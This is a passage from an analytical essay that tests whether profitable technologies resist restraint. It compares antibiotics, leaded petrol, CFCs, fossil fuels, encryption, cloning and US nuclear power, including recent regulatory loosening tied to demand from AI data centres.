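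The same company used the same technology under the same health secretary, and it succeeded with the product that was worth more. The capture hypothesis predicts this, but there are other explanations. Officials have wide discretion to cancel research contracts, whereas the law requires the FDA to judge a vaccine on evidence. The evidence here was disputed but fairly good. Alvarado (2026) reported in June, in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*, that FDA staff had pointed out shortcomings in the data. The agency's outside advisers then supported the vaccine unanimously (BioPharma Dive, *Vaccine development*). It may also have helped that Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine division when it refused the application, had left the agency.

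The government continued to buy mRNA vaccines that already had a market. *CDC Awards Pfizer $1.24 Billion for Updated Covid Vaccines* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine *The New American*, described the new contracts as a defeat for Kennedy's supporters. Pfizer's profits may have protected this vaccine, but the millions of people who were used to getting it may have protected it too.

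Manufacturers did not lead the resistance to Kennedy's broader changes to vaccine policy. Medical associations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, brought the lawsuit in which a federal court blocked some of those changes, as BioPharma Dive reported. Companies may have been reluctant to sue the government while agencies under Kennedy were deciding whether to approve and buy their products. A large stake can make a company more willing to defend a product but also more cautious about other disputes with its regulator.

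### Penicillin's eleven years

A few people tried to use penicillin in the eleven years between Fleming's observation and the start of serious development. Cecil Paine, a doctor in Sheffield, cured babies' eye infections with a crude extract of the mould in 1930, but didn't publish the result. Chemists in London tried to purify penicillin soon afterwards and gave up because it was unstable. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began serious work at Oxford in 1939, showed that the drug protected infected mice in 1940 and gave it to a patient with a severe infection in 1941.

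Nobody restrained penicillin, and low expected profit doesn't obviously explain the delay either. During the same period, the German company Bayer tested large numbers of chemicals against bacterial infections, and in 1932 it discovered Prontosil, the first widely used drug of this kind. Bayer must have expected people to buy a cure, since it paid for the search. Penicillin's chemistry was difficult, and until Prontosil many doctors doubted that any drug could kill bacteria throughout the body without poisoning the patient.

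Money mattered more once penicillin had been shown to work. The Oxford group depended on grants and could make so little of the drug that its first patient recovered for a few days, then died when the supply ran out. Mass production began when the American and British governments wanted penicillin for wounded soldiers. Nobody held a patent on penicillin itself, so companies could not keep rivals from selling it, but wartime government support made factories worth building.

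### Why new antibiotics earn so little

Each use of an antibiotic gives bacteria another chance to evolve resistance, so hospitals use antibiotics only when necessary and hold the newest ones in reserve. This practice, called stewardship, is restraint in the ordinary sense, since doctors could prescribe a new antibiotic more widely but choose not to because of the risk of resistance.

Stewardship, which restricts the use of new antibiotics, reduces their sales. NICE, which assesses the value of treatments for Britain's National Health Service, explains in *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* that strict controls on use make new antibiotics unattractive to companies. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* acknowledges that a company could not survive by developing antibiotics that stay on the shelf until patients need them. Restraint on use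 therefore contributes to low earnings, which lead companies to neglect development. Under the capture hypothesis, low earnings instead make restraint easier.

Stewardship is one cause of the poor returns that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated. Two others are that patients take antibiotics for a short time and that old antibiotics are cheap.

Several small companies have gone bankrupt even after the FDA approved their antibiotics, and many large ones have abandoned the field, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. Achaogen won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018, sold less than $1 million of it that year, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. The company had already paid for its trials and satisfied the regulator. It failed because too few customers wanted to pay for the drug, not because of a ban or a scientific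 failure.

Limits on antibiotics met far more opposition on American farms, where customers were buying them in bulk. In 1977 the FDA proposed to end or restrict the addition of penicillin and tetracyclines to animal feed, because it could encourage bacterial resistance. Drug companies and farmers objected, and Congress asked for more research. Until 2017, American farmers could use medically important antibiotics to make healthy animals grow faster. This is better evidence for the capture hypothesis than anything in the history of hospital antibiotics, though farmers were defending their own cost savings as well as the drug companies' sales.

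Antibiotics as a whole are therefore a poor example of restraint. People have deliberately limited their use, but nobody has tried to stop companies from inventing new ones, and governments have begun offering to pay for them.

### Paying for antibiotics without using them

A *pull incentive* is a promised payment for a successful product. For antibiotics, the leading proposal is a subscription, in which a government pays a fixed amount each year for access to a drug, however much of it doctors use. Suppose a new antibiotic costs £1,000 a course and hospitals use 10,000 courses a year. If stewardship (careful prescribing) cuts this to 2,000, the maker's income falls from £10 million to £2 million. With a subscription of £10 million a year, its income stays the same.

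Subscriptions can thus raise a maker's earnings without giving it a reason to fight limits on use. In the lobbying contest described earlier, the maker's stake in defeating a restriction depends on the income it would lose, which need not be related to its total income. A company that depends on a subscription would lose a lot of income if the government ended the contract, but little from stricter stewardship.

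In July 2022 the United Kingdom became the first country to award contracts of this kind, for two antibiotics. The larger scheme that followed has a budget of £100 million a year and pays £5 million to £20 million a year for each contract, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. That is enough for 5 to 20 drugs. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by members of Parliament, praised the model as world-leading but criticised the slow progress against resistant infections in people.

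The scheme is also late. NHS England invited companies to bid in August 2024 and planned to start the contracts on 1 April 2026. In June 2026, the health minister Sharon Hodgson told Parliament that companies would probably receive contracts in November and that these would begin in the first quarter of 2027 (Hodgson, 2026, *Antimicrobials*). A government progress report published on 4 December confirmed a start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*).

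The United States has discussed but not adopted a much larger scheme, the PASTEUR Act, under which the government would pay $75 million to $300 million a year for each qualifying drug. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and have reintroduced it several times. As of its reintroduction in early 2026, neither chamber had held a floor vote on it, CIDRAP reported. The new House version would score each drug on its novelty and its benefits to patients and public health, in response to complaints that officials would have too much freedom to choose which drugs to reward. Senators introduced their own version in June, according to *Young, Bennet Introduce PASTEUR Act to Fight Antimicrobial Resistance* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026).

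Antibiotic companies have lobbied for the bill. Citeline's *Industry Refuses To Let Congress Forget PASTEUR Act* reported that the chief executive of Melinta, an antibiotic maker that had been through bankruptcy, urged senators to pass it. The companies' lack of success fits Stigler's idea that the smallest industries struggle to obtain favourable laws, especially now that many large drug companies have left the field. But the bill has support from both parties and from infectious disease doctors, and some lawmakers found it too complicated. Its cost could be another obstacle.

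The bill would provide $6 billion, according to the Office of Representative Buddy Carter's *PASTEUR Act 2026 One Pager* (2026). With ten-year contracts, this would pay for two of the most valuable antibiotics at the highest rate or eight of the least valuable at the lowest.

Even the highest payment might not persuade a company to begin a new project. At the 11% discount rate that Sertkaya and colleagues used, ten years of payments at $300 million a year are worth about $1.8 billion when the drug goes on sale. Ten years earlier, when the company is deciding whether to start laboratory tests, they would be worth about $620 million if success were certain. With a 3.3% chance of success, the expected value falls to about $20 million, far below the $100 million that Sertkaya and colleagues thought a company would want. The subscription would be worth far more to a company in Achaogen's position,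 with an approved drug and hardly any sales.

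## Comparisons across technologies, including profitable ones that were banned

Most of the vaccines and antibiotics described above had small or uncertain markets, so they are weak evidence about what happens when critics attack a product that earns a lot of money. Leaded petrol, CFC refrigerants and fossil fuels are better tests because all three made money on a large scale. Governments eventually banned the first two.

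### A catalogue of abandoned technologies

The largest collection is a list of about 160 candidate cases that Maas described in online comments. It includes technologies that one actor gave up alone, that several gave up together, or that outsiders stopped. Maas warned that many of the cases needed much more investigation, and he said his ratings of the strength of the restraint were subjective.

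In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas separates technologies that arrived late from those that people deliberately abandoned. He gives six causes of delay. Sometimes nobody noticed an easy improvement, as when weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Investors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other delays came from local taste, from government policy (Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years), from quarrels inside bureaucracies, and from earlier choices that drew money and attention elsewhere. Few of these delays were deliberate attempts to restrain a technology.

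The abandoned technologies are a closer comparison. The American, British and Soviet governments gave up radiological weapons. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States dropped a scheme to protect its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit, and a Soviet committee ended work on a national computer network. But all the examples in this part of the essay were government projects or depended on government money. Officials could end them by refusing to pay, and no company had to stop selling a product its customers wanted. The examples are therefore poor evidence about how private profit affects restraint, though they are good evidence that governments sometimes forgo weapons and prestige projects.

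Maas also suggests that people found it easier to hold back without an international agreement when the work was long and its payoff uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. He thought these features were weaker or absent in AI. The lack of intermediate products is close to the capture hypothesis, because early sales pay for the next stage of development and create customers who would miss the product. But control by a single institution makes a technology easier to stop however much it earns, because only one organisation has to change its mind.

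Some of the cases may have nothing to do with restraint. In the 1900s electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. One reader objected that batteries were a much more likely explanation, since they could not match petrol engines until recently, and asked how many other cases had ordinary economic or military causes. Another replied that the two kinds of explanation overlap, because electric cars seemed feminine partly because they had a short range and did not need to be cranked by hand. According to an investigation in The Nation (2000), the engineer Charles Kettering invented an electric starter in 1911 that removed the need to crank petrol cars too.

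Counting technologies that were simply too expensive as restrained would exaggerate the link between low profit and restraint, just as counting neglected ones would.

### Why a catalogue cannot settle the question

Even a catalogue without mistakes leaves out the technologies that critics failed to stop, as do Heninger's three case studies. Suppose critics stopped 160 technologies, of which 120 would have earned their makers little and 40 would have earned them a lot. If critics had tried to stop 1,200 low-earning technologies and 400 high-earning ones, they succeeded with 10% of each kind, and profit made no difference. The catalogue would be identical if they had tried to stop only 300 low-earning ones, but they would then have succeeded with 40% of those and only 10% of the high-earning ones.

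Maas also thinks his list underestimates how common restraint is, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent and rarely hear about the ones nobody built. When a government gives up a technology because of its risks, historians may later assume that it would never have worked.

It is hard to say which way the missing cases would bias a comparison. Catalogues probably miss more of the low-earning technologies, because a banned product leaves behind factories, customers and lawsuits, while an idea that a few scientists quietly dropped may leave nothing. But nobody knows what an unbuilt technology would have earned, and a researcher who always guesses "not much" will find the link that the capture hypothesis predicts.

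### Leaded petrol

An engine knocks when its fuel ignites too early, which wastes power and can damage the engine. On 9 December 1921 Thomas Midgley, who worked for Kettering at General Motors (GM), found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented knocking. The first leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio on 2 February 1923, as Kovarik recounts in *ETHYL*.

Midgley already knew another remedy. In October 1921 he had driven to a meeting of engineers in a car that ran on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol, and had praised the mixture's advantages. The Nation argues that GM chose lead because it could patent the additive, whereas anybody with a still could make alcohol. In March 1923 Midgley told Kettering that they could expect to treat at least 20% of the petrol sold in the country and take in 3 cents a gallon. Americans were buying about 6 billion gallons a year, so Kovarik calculated the income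 as:

6 billion × 20% × $0.03 = $36 million a year

The additive cost less than 1 cent per gallon of petrol to make and distribute, which left more than $24 million in gross profit. Within ten years, the market had doubled in size, 80% of it was using the additive, and income had grown to almost $300 million a year.

Scientists warned about leaded petrol before sales began. In October 1922 a laboratory director at the US Public Health Service called the lead additive a "serious menace to public health". Workers who made it began to die of lead poisoning in 1923, and more deaths in 1924 caused a public outcry. New York City banned leaded petrol, and in 1925 the makers suspended sales while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. Critics had restrained a very profitable product, but only briefly. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed in 1926, and in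 1928 the Surgeon General urged New York to lift its ban.

The committee also asked for more research, and for the next forty years the government left that research to the industry. GM, DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation (which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive) gave $130,000 to found a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's chief medical consultant. He told Congress in 1966 that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe exposure to lead, and that in 30 years it had found no harm to the general public. Critics who had to prove harm therefore depended largely on the industry's own research.

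GM's connection with leaded petrol weakened before regulators acted. The patents expired in 1947 and competitors entered the market. In 1962 GM and Standard Oil sold Ethyl for $200 million to a paper company one eighteenth of its size. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that industry had raised people's exposure to lead about a hundredfold, which discredited Kehoe's claim that high levels were natural. In January 1970 GM announced that it would meet new clean-air laws by fitting cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so it now needed its customers to buy unleaded petrol. By 1986 American regulators had removed nearly all the lead from petrol for cars. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

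This history fits the capture hypothesis fairly well, since the additive's richest defenders had left before regulators succeeded. But Ethyl was still making healthy profits when GM sold it, and GM changed sides because of smog. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* notes that there were very few public health regulations when GM introduced its new fuel, so a much less profitable additive might have survived the 1920s as easily. By the 1970s, even a more profitable one might have been restrained. *Ethyl lead gas history* counts fifty years before scientists, courts or regulators had any influence on the industry, which is a very long time for such a well-known poison, even allowing for the brief suspension in 1925.

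### CFCs

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at GM in the 1920s. They are cheap, do not burn and are not poisonous, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. At the time, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

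*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont responded by promising to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile paid for a publicity campaign against regulation. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. The campaign failed. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and other companies followed. The United States banned most CFC sprays by 1978.

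Spray cans were then the largest use of CFCs, and DuPont was defending a growing business, so the ban is evidence against the capture hypothesis. But consumers lost very little, because they could buy pump-action sprays instead.

The ban also made the CFC business less worth defending against a second restriction. It left American producers with more factories than they needed and unable to raise prices, so by the 1980s DuPont was making little profit from its two main CFCs. But low profit was not enough to bring about further restrictions. In 1980, when the EPA proposed extending the rules to other uses, DuPont helped organise a lobbying group, and the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, had no enthusiasm for new regulation.

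The deadlock ended after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont said it would be prudent to limit worldwide CFC emissions, and that substitutes could be on sale in about five years given the necessary incentives. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. On 24 March 1988 DuPont called for a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company was selling $600 million of CFCs a year, about a quarter of the world's supply, which implies a world market of roughly $2.4 billion.

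Maxwell and Briscoe argue that international regulation had become good business for DuPont. Suppose a company sells 100 million pounds of an old chemical a year at $1 a pound and makes 3 cents of profit on each pound, or $3 million in total. A safer chemical would sell for $7 a pound and bring in $1 of profit, but nobody will buy it while the old one is available. If governments ban the old chemical and customers buy 40 million pounds of the new one, the company's profit rises to $40 million, before the cost of new factories. In the lobbying contest described earlier, this company's stake in defeating the ban is negative, so it should spend money to get the ban passed.

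These numbers are invented, but DuPont's position was similar. Producers expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Most users could afford the increase, because refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. Users mainly wanted enough time to avoid scrapping equipment they already owned.

DuPont said that it had followed the science. Smith (1998) found that the company gave different explanations to different audiences, so its real strategy is hard to determine. Commercial interest explains its 1986 change of position better than its 1988 one. Three weeks before DuPont called for a phase-out in 1988, its chairman had said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The company's commercial prospects hardly changed in those three weeks, but an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen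 by up to 3% over some densely populated areas. The report was alarming, and it also made stricter regulation almost certain, so scientific and commercial motives are hard to separate even for the 1988 change.

The new business was less lucrative than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs, and environmental groups persuaded Congress to limit some of the substitutes. The treaty was a great success for the ozone layer. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits it with ending 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

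CFCs therefore look lucrative if we measure sales, but unprofitable if we measure what DuPont, the largest maker, stood to lose from a ban. The capture hypothesis predicts the ban only on the second measure, which is harder to obtain. Maxwell and Briscoe had to reconstruct it from DuPont's prices, capacity and plans.

### Fossil fuels

Fossil fuels earn far more than lead additives or CFCs did. Customers spend trillions of dollars a year on them, roughly a thousand times the world's CFC sales in 1988. Governments have taxed fossil fuels, tightened pollution limits and paid for alternatives, yet the world burns more of them now than in 1992, when countries signed the first climate treaty.

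Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than ozone policy. The CFC ban spread its costs thinly among many users and rewarded a few powerful producers. Cutting carbon emissions would impose much of the cost on a few industries and spread the benefits over everyone. This is Olson's argument about small groups, and it fits the record. But the profits of oil and coal companies are only one reason for the lack of restraint. A sudden ban would also have hurt drivers and householders badly, since they had no substitute for their fuel for most of this period.

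### The argument from substitutes

The importance of alternatives to fossil fuels recalls Barnett and colleagues' rival explanation for the restraint of nuclear power, in which the makers' profits hardly matter. They expect restraint to be easy where a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, and to fail where no substitute can provide the technology's large, quick advantages.

Leaded petrol looks like a counterexample, because alcohol also prevented knocking and lead still stayed in use for sixty years. Whether alcohol was a close substitute depends partly on how much was needed and how much could be made. One part of the lead additive treated 1,000 parts of petrol, so the 1.2 billion gallons in Midgley's forecast needed about 1.2 million gallons of additive. The same volume of fuel would have contained 360 million gallons of alcohol at the strength he had used in his demonstration.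 A Ford employee reported in 1925 that a German company was making 60,000 gallons of synthetic alcohol for fuel a month, or 720,000 gallons a year.

Replacing lead with alcohol would therefore have required a new industry, but building one was possible. In the 1930s British drivers could buy brands of petrol with 16% or 30% alcohol, and Standard Oil of New Jersey owned part of one of them. In the United States, no company could expect patent profits from building such an industry, and the oil companies opposed it. Low captured value can therefore weaken restraint on a harmful technology when it is the safer substitute that earns little.

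CFCs raise a different difficulty, because the best substitutes were not ready when governments agreed to act. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the common claim that substitutes were already available. She counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with patents on air pollutants with similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Patents on the substitutes had been flat before 1987. After the Montreal Protocol they rose by about 400% from their earlier level, or by 135% by a second statistical method. Scientific articles increased even more.

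Patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Dugoua argues that if companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable, patents would have jumped once, immediately after the signing, because any company that waited risked losing the patent to a competitor. Her account of the early 1980s also suggests that companies were not hiding finished inventions. Manufacturers had abandoned their research on substitutes around 1981 because they expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign that regulation would force anyone to buy them.

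The claim that substitutes existed is partly right, though. Chemists had known about some of these molecules since the 1930s, and DuPont already believed in 1986 that it could sell substitutes within about five years. Companies still had to test whether they were poisonous, find cheap ways to make them and redesign equipment. Negotiators could agree to a ban without a finished substitute because they had good reason to expect one. The first target was also modest. Once companies had started work and the expected cost had fallen, governments agreed in 1990 and 1992 to end production completely.

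Drago makes a similar point in reply to Barnett and colleagues, using renewable energy. When people recognised the harm that fossil fuels were doing, governments subsidised wind and solar power until they could compete. Drago expects the worst technologies to create the largest markets for safer alternatives. He also accuses Barnett and colleagues of retreating from a claim that technologies emerge almost as soon as they become possible to a narrower claim about those with decisive advantages. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI meant to keep people economically useful, so he has a commercial interest in this debate too.)

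The CFC treaty supports Drago's view better than renewable energy does, since renewables have not yet ended fossil fuel use. But neither example involves a technology that gives one country a quick advantage over another. A country that kept using CFCs would have gained slightly cheaper refrigerators but risked restrictions on its exports under the treaty. Dugoua's findings are therefore consistent with Barnett and colleagues' view that nobody can forgo a technology that offers a large military or economic advantage.

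### Nuclear weapons, encryption and human cloning

Nuclear weapons are Barnett and colleagues' main example of a technology without a substitute. They are far more powerful than any other weapon, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Yet Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so at least 22 of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal.

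The two facts are compatible because many countries gave up the weapons while others kept them. Some of the countries that gave them up could rely on an ally's weapons as a partial substitute, and some had only considered a programme. The record is more encouraging if restraint doesn't require every country to take part. It can't be used to test the capture hypothesis, because these were government projects.

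In the 1990s the United States tried to control strong encryption, which makes messages unreadable to outsiders. It restricted exports of the software by classifying it as a munition, and promoted the Clipper chip, a device that would have let officials read messages. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

It is unclear how much profit mattered in the case of encryption. The programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, one of the best-known encryption programs, in 1991, and a free program has no profits to pay for its defence. American software companies did have money at stake because foreign customers wanted strong encryption, and they lobbied against the export rules. But anyone could copy PGP in minutes, which would have made it hard to suppress regardless of its earnings or the quality of the alternatives. The case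 may therefore be better evidence about the effect of easy copying than about the effects of profit or substitutes.

Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest example to explain. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. President Clinton then stopped federal funding for research on cloning humans, and other governments took similar steps. In 2024, Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, reviewed *Wired* magazine's coverage of cloning from 1997 to 2002. Its writers repeatedly called human cloning inevitable and expected secret laboratories to serve rich customers, such as a grieving father who wanted his son back. A February 2001 cover story predicted that somebody would clone a person within 12 months.

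Karpf thinks the predictions failed because the people who made them misunderstood how scientists work. Cloning Dolly took 277 attempts. A university team that secretly tried to clone a human would have had to deceive its ethics board for years, and everyone involved would have risked their career. Private investors accept the risk that a product will fail, but they seldom pay for basic research when nobody can say whether it will lead to a product. One of the companies in the *Wired* story, Infigen, apparently got most of its income from patent lawsuits, and it closed in 2003 after losing one.

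A few wealthy customers were not enough to create a cloning industry, so the capture hypothesis would predict that cloning would be stopped. The slow payoff that Barnett and colleagues emphasise would also explain the outcome. Cloning also has an obvious substitute, since most people can have children without it. Because it was technically difficult and widely unpopular as well, almost any theory of restraint would have made the same prediction.

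### Coding the cases

The table sorts these cases by what the makers earned, whether close substitutes existed and what happened. It splits leaded petrol and CFCs into two periods or uses each, because their profits and outcomes changed. By 1970 refiners could prevent knocking without lead, but at a higher cost.

| Technology | Makers' earnings | Close substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1926–1970 | High | Disputed | Almost no restraint |
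| Leaded petrol in the US after 1970 | Falling but substantial | Yes | Nearly eliminated by 1986 |
| CFCs in American spray cans, 1974–1978 | High | Yes | Banned |
| CFCs in other products, 1985–1995 | Large sales, low profits | Expected, at several times the price | Banned |
| Fossil fuels | Very high | Few until recently | Barely restrained |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments paid | None | Most programmes abandoned |
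| Strong encryption, 1990s | Mixed | None | Restraint failed |
| Human cloning | Low | Yes, for most people | Not developed |

If we leave out nuclear weapons, the capture hypothesis is right in three to six of the seven remaining cases. It is right about early leaded petrol, fossil fuels and human cloning, and wrong about spray cans. The other three cases depend on how we classify earnings that were falling, mixed or large only when measured by sales.

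The substitutes argument is right about five of the seven cases. The other two depend on whether alcohol was a close substitute for lead in the 1920s and whether a chemical that costs several times as much as a CFC is a close substitute for it. The argument therefore does somewhat better on this list.

A different selection of technologies could reverse that lead. Barnett and colleagues chose encryption as an example because it fits their theory. AI Impacts lists geoengineering as a technology that opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back. Geoengineering would earn private companies little and has no equally fast substitute, so adding it would support the capture hypothesis and, unless we count slow cuts in emissions as a substitute, weaken its rival.

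The choice of dates matters as much as the choice of technologies. Leaded petrol would seem too profitable to restrain in a history that ended in 1969, but would count as a successful ban in one that began in 1970. A fairer comparison would fix the period and the measure of earnings before looking at the outcome.

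## The same technology when its private value differs

Leaded petrol, encryption and cloning differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of profit. A better test is to compare cases of the same technology where its private value differs but its dangers are much the same. For example, a reactor emits the same radiation whoever buys its electricity, and a gas well poses the same risk to groundwater whether the farmer or the government owns the gas.

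Private value is never the only thing that varies, though. Countries where landowners own the gas under their land also differ from other countries in geology and politics, and technology companies began buying nuclear power when many people already wanted more of it for climate reasons. The table lists the main confounder for each of four cases.

| Technology | Who could profit | What differed | Outcome | Main confounder |
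|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Reactor owners and designers | Demand from data centres since 2024 | Rules loosened, but this began earlier | Climate and energy security |
| Solar geoengineering | Almost nobody, then a few start-ups | Arrival of investors' money | More bans | Conspiracy theories |
| Shale gas | Gas companies everywhere, landowners mostly in the US | Who owned the gas | Boom in much of the US, bans in parts of Europe and in New York | Geology and crowding |
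| Genetically modified crops | Seed companies, but nobody for Golden Rice | Whether anyone sold the seed for profit | Commercial crops spread in the Americas, Golden Rice stalled | Technical problems, and who eats the crop |

### Nuclear power

To estimate what the United States gives up by making reactors so expensive to build, AI Impacts imagined moving a fifth of the country's electricity from coal to nuclear power. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If better regulation made nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the saving would be:

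4 billion × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

The $20 is a rough judgement. By one estimate, American nuclear electricity costs $150 per megawatt-hour, about 80% of which is construction. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American cost, so at Korean construction costs the total would be $150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4), or $60. Electricity from coal costs $70 to $160 and from natural gas $40 to $70, so replacing gas would save very little.

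The table also includes the benefits to everyone else. AI Impacts counted deaths from air pollution but put no dollar value on them, so the table uses the $4.77 million per life that Sertkaya and colleagues used for antibiotics.

| Yearly benefit of nuclear power | If it replaces coal | If it replaces natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | $16 billion | About zero |
| Less climate damage | $30 billion | $20 billion |
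| Deaths avoided | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Value of those lives | $95 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $141 billion | $30 billion |

Even if power companies kept all the savings on electricity, they would capture only 11% of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power and almost none of the benefit of replacing gas. American gas became very cheap after 2008, so for more than a decade new reactors offered large public benefits but little return to investors. The capture hypothesis predicts that such a technology will be easy to restrain.

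However, the restraint began when reactors looked like a good investment. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) counts 133 completed reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, and only two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, which AI Impacts attributes to increasingly strict safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sometimes changed the rules while a plant was under construction. Reactors had been getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, according to AI Impacts. Their poor earnings since then are therefore partly a result of restraint. (High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry in the 1970s, so regulation was not the only cause.)

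Germany closed reactors that were still worth a lot to their owners. A finished reactor is cheap to run because most of the expense is in building it. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Angela Merkel's government decided to close all of Germany's reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, did $1.8 billion of climate damage and caused 1,100 extra deaths, while avoiding only $0.2 billion in accident risk and waste. The power companies sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

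France and Italy made opposite choices about nuclear power, and neither choice had much to do with how much private companies could earn. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government decided, without a parliamentary debate, to get most of the country's electricity from reactors. France had anti-nuclear protests, but a state-owned company ran the programme and the government wanted to depend less on imported oil. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, when 94% voted against a government plan for new reactors.

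### Data centres and American nuclear rules

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy all the electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for twenty years once it restarts. The reactor stands next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2025), it ran safely until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. The owner plans to spend about $1.6 billion to reopen it. The reactor's history and location have not changed since 2019, but it now has a customer willing to pay enough for its electricity.

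The reactor had closed because it earned too little, not because regulators shut it, so its return does not show restraint being lifted. Other technology companies followed Microsoft. *Beyond the Hype* (Pendleton and Schuessler, 2026) reports that by March 2026 they had announced agreements that could supply up to 13 gigawatts. That is about an eighth of the country's existing nuclear capacity. The capture hypothesis also predicts that safety rules will loosen once more money is at stake. If these customers caused the loosening, it should have begun after they arrived.

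In 2009 the nuclear industry tried to overturn bans on new reactors in six states and failed in all of them, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*, which used figures from an anti-nuclear group. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022, according to the Department of Energy. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* links the early repeals to states' efforts to cut carbon emissions. R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power* also credits public interest in cleaner power, along with a better understanding of nuclear safety.

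Public opinion had also shifted more than a year before Microsoft's contract. The share of Americans who favoured more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 57% in mid-2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing share of Americans favor more nuclear power*.

Congress also passed its main reform, the ADVANCE Act, before the contract, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy Act of 2023* (2024) justified the bill mainly by clean energy, jobs and competition with Russia and China. But the committee also listed letters of support from the industry's trade association and from reactor start-ups such as Oklo, TerraPower and X-energy, which had few or no sales but a lot to gain. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised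 nuclear safety, complained that the act would make the NRC protect the industry's finances as well as the public.

After 2024 the changes came faster and were linked more explicitly to AI. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. Trump administration officials named AI among the industries that nuclear energy could power. Another order signed that day cleared the way for reactors on public land to supply military facilities and AI data centres, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Signs Executive Orders to Boost Nuclear Energy, Reduce Oversight*. The NRC has since adopted a rule that lets it rely on the Energy and War departments' safety reviews when it licenses commercial versions of reactors those departments have authorised (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously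 Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*).

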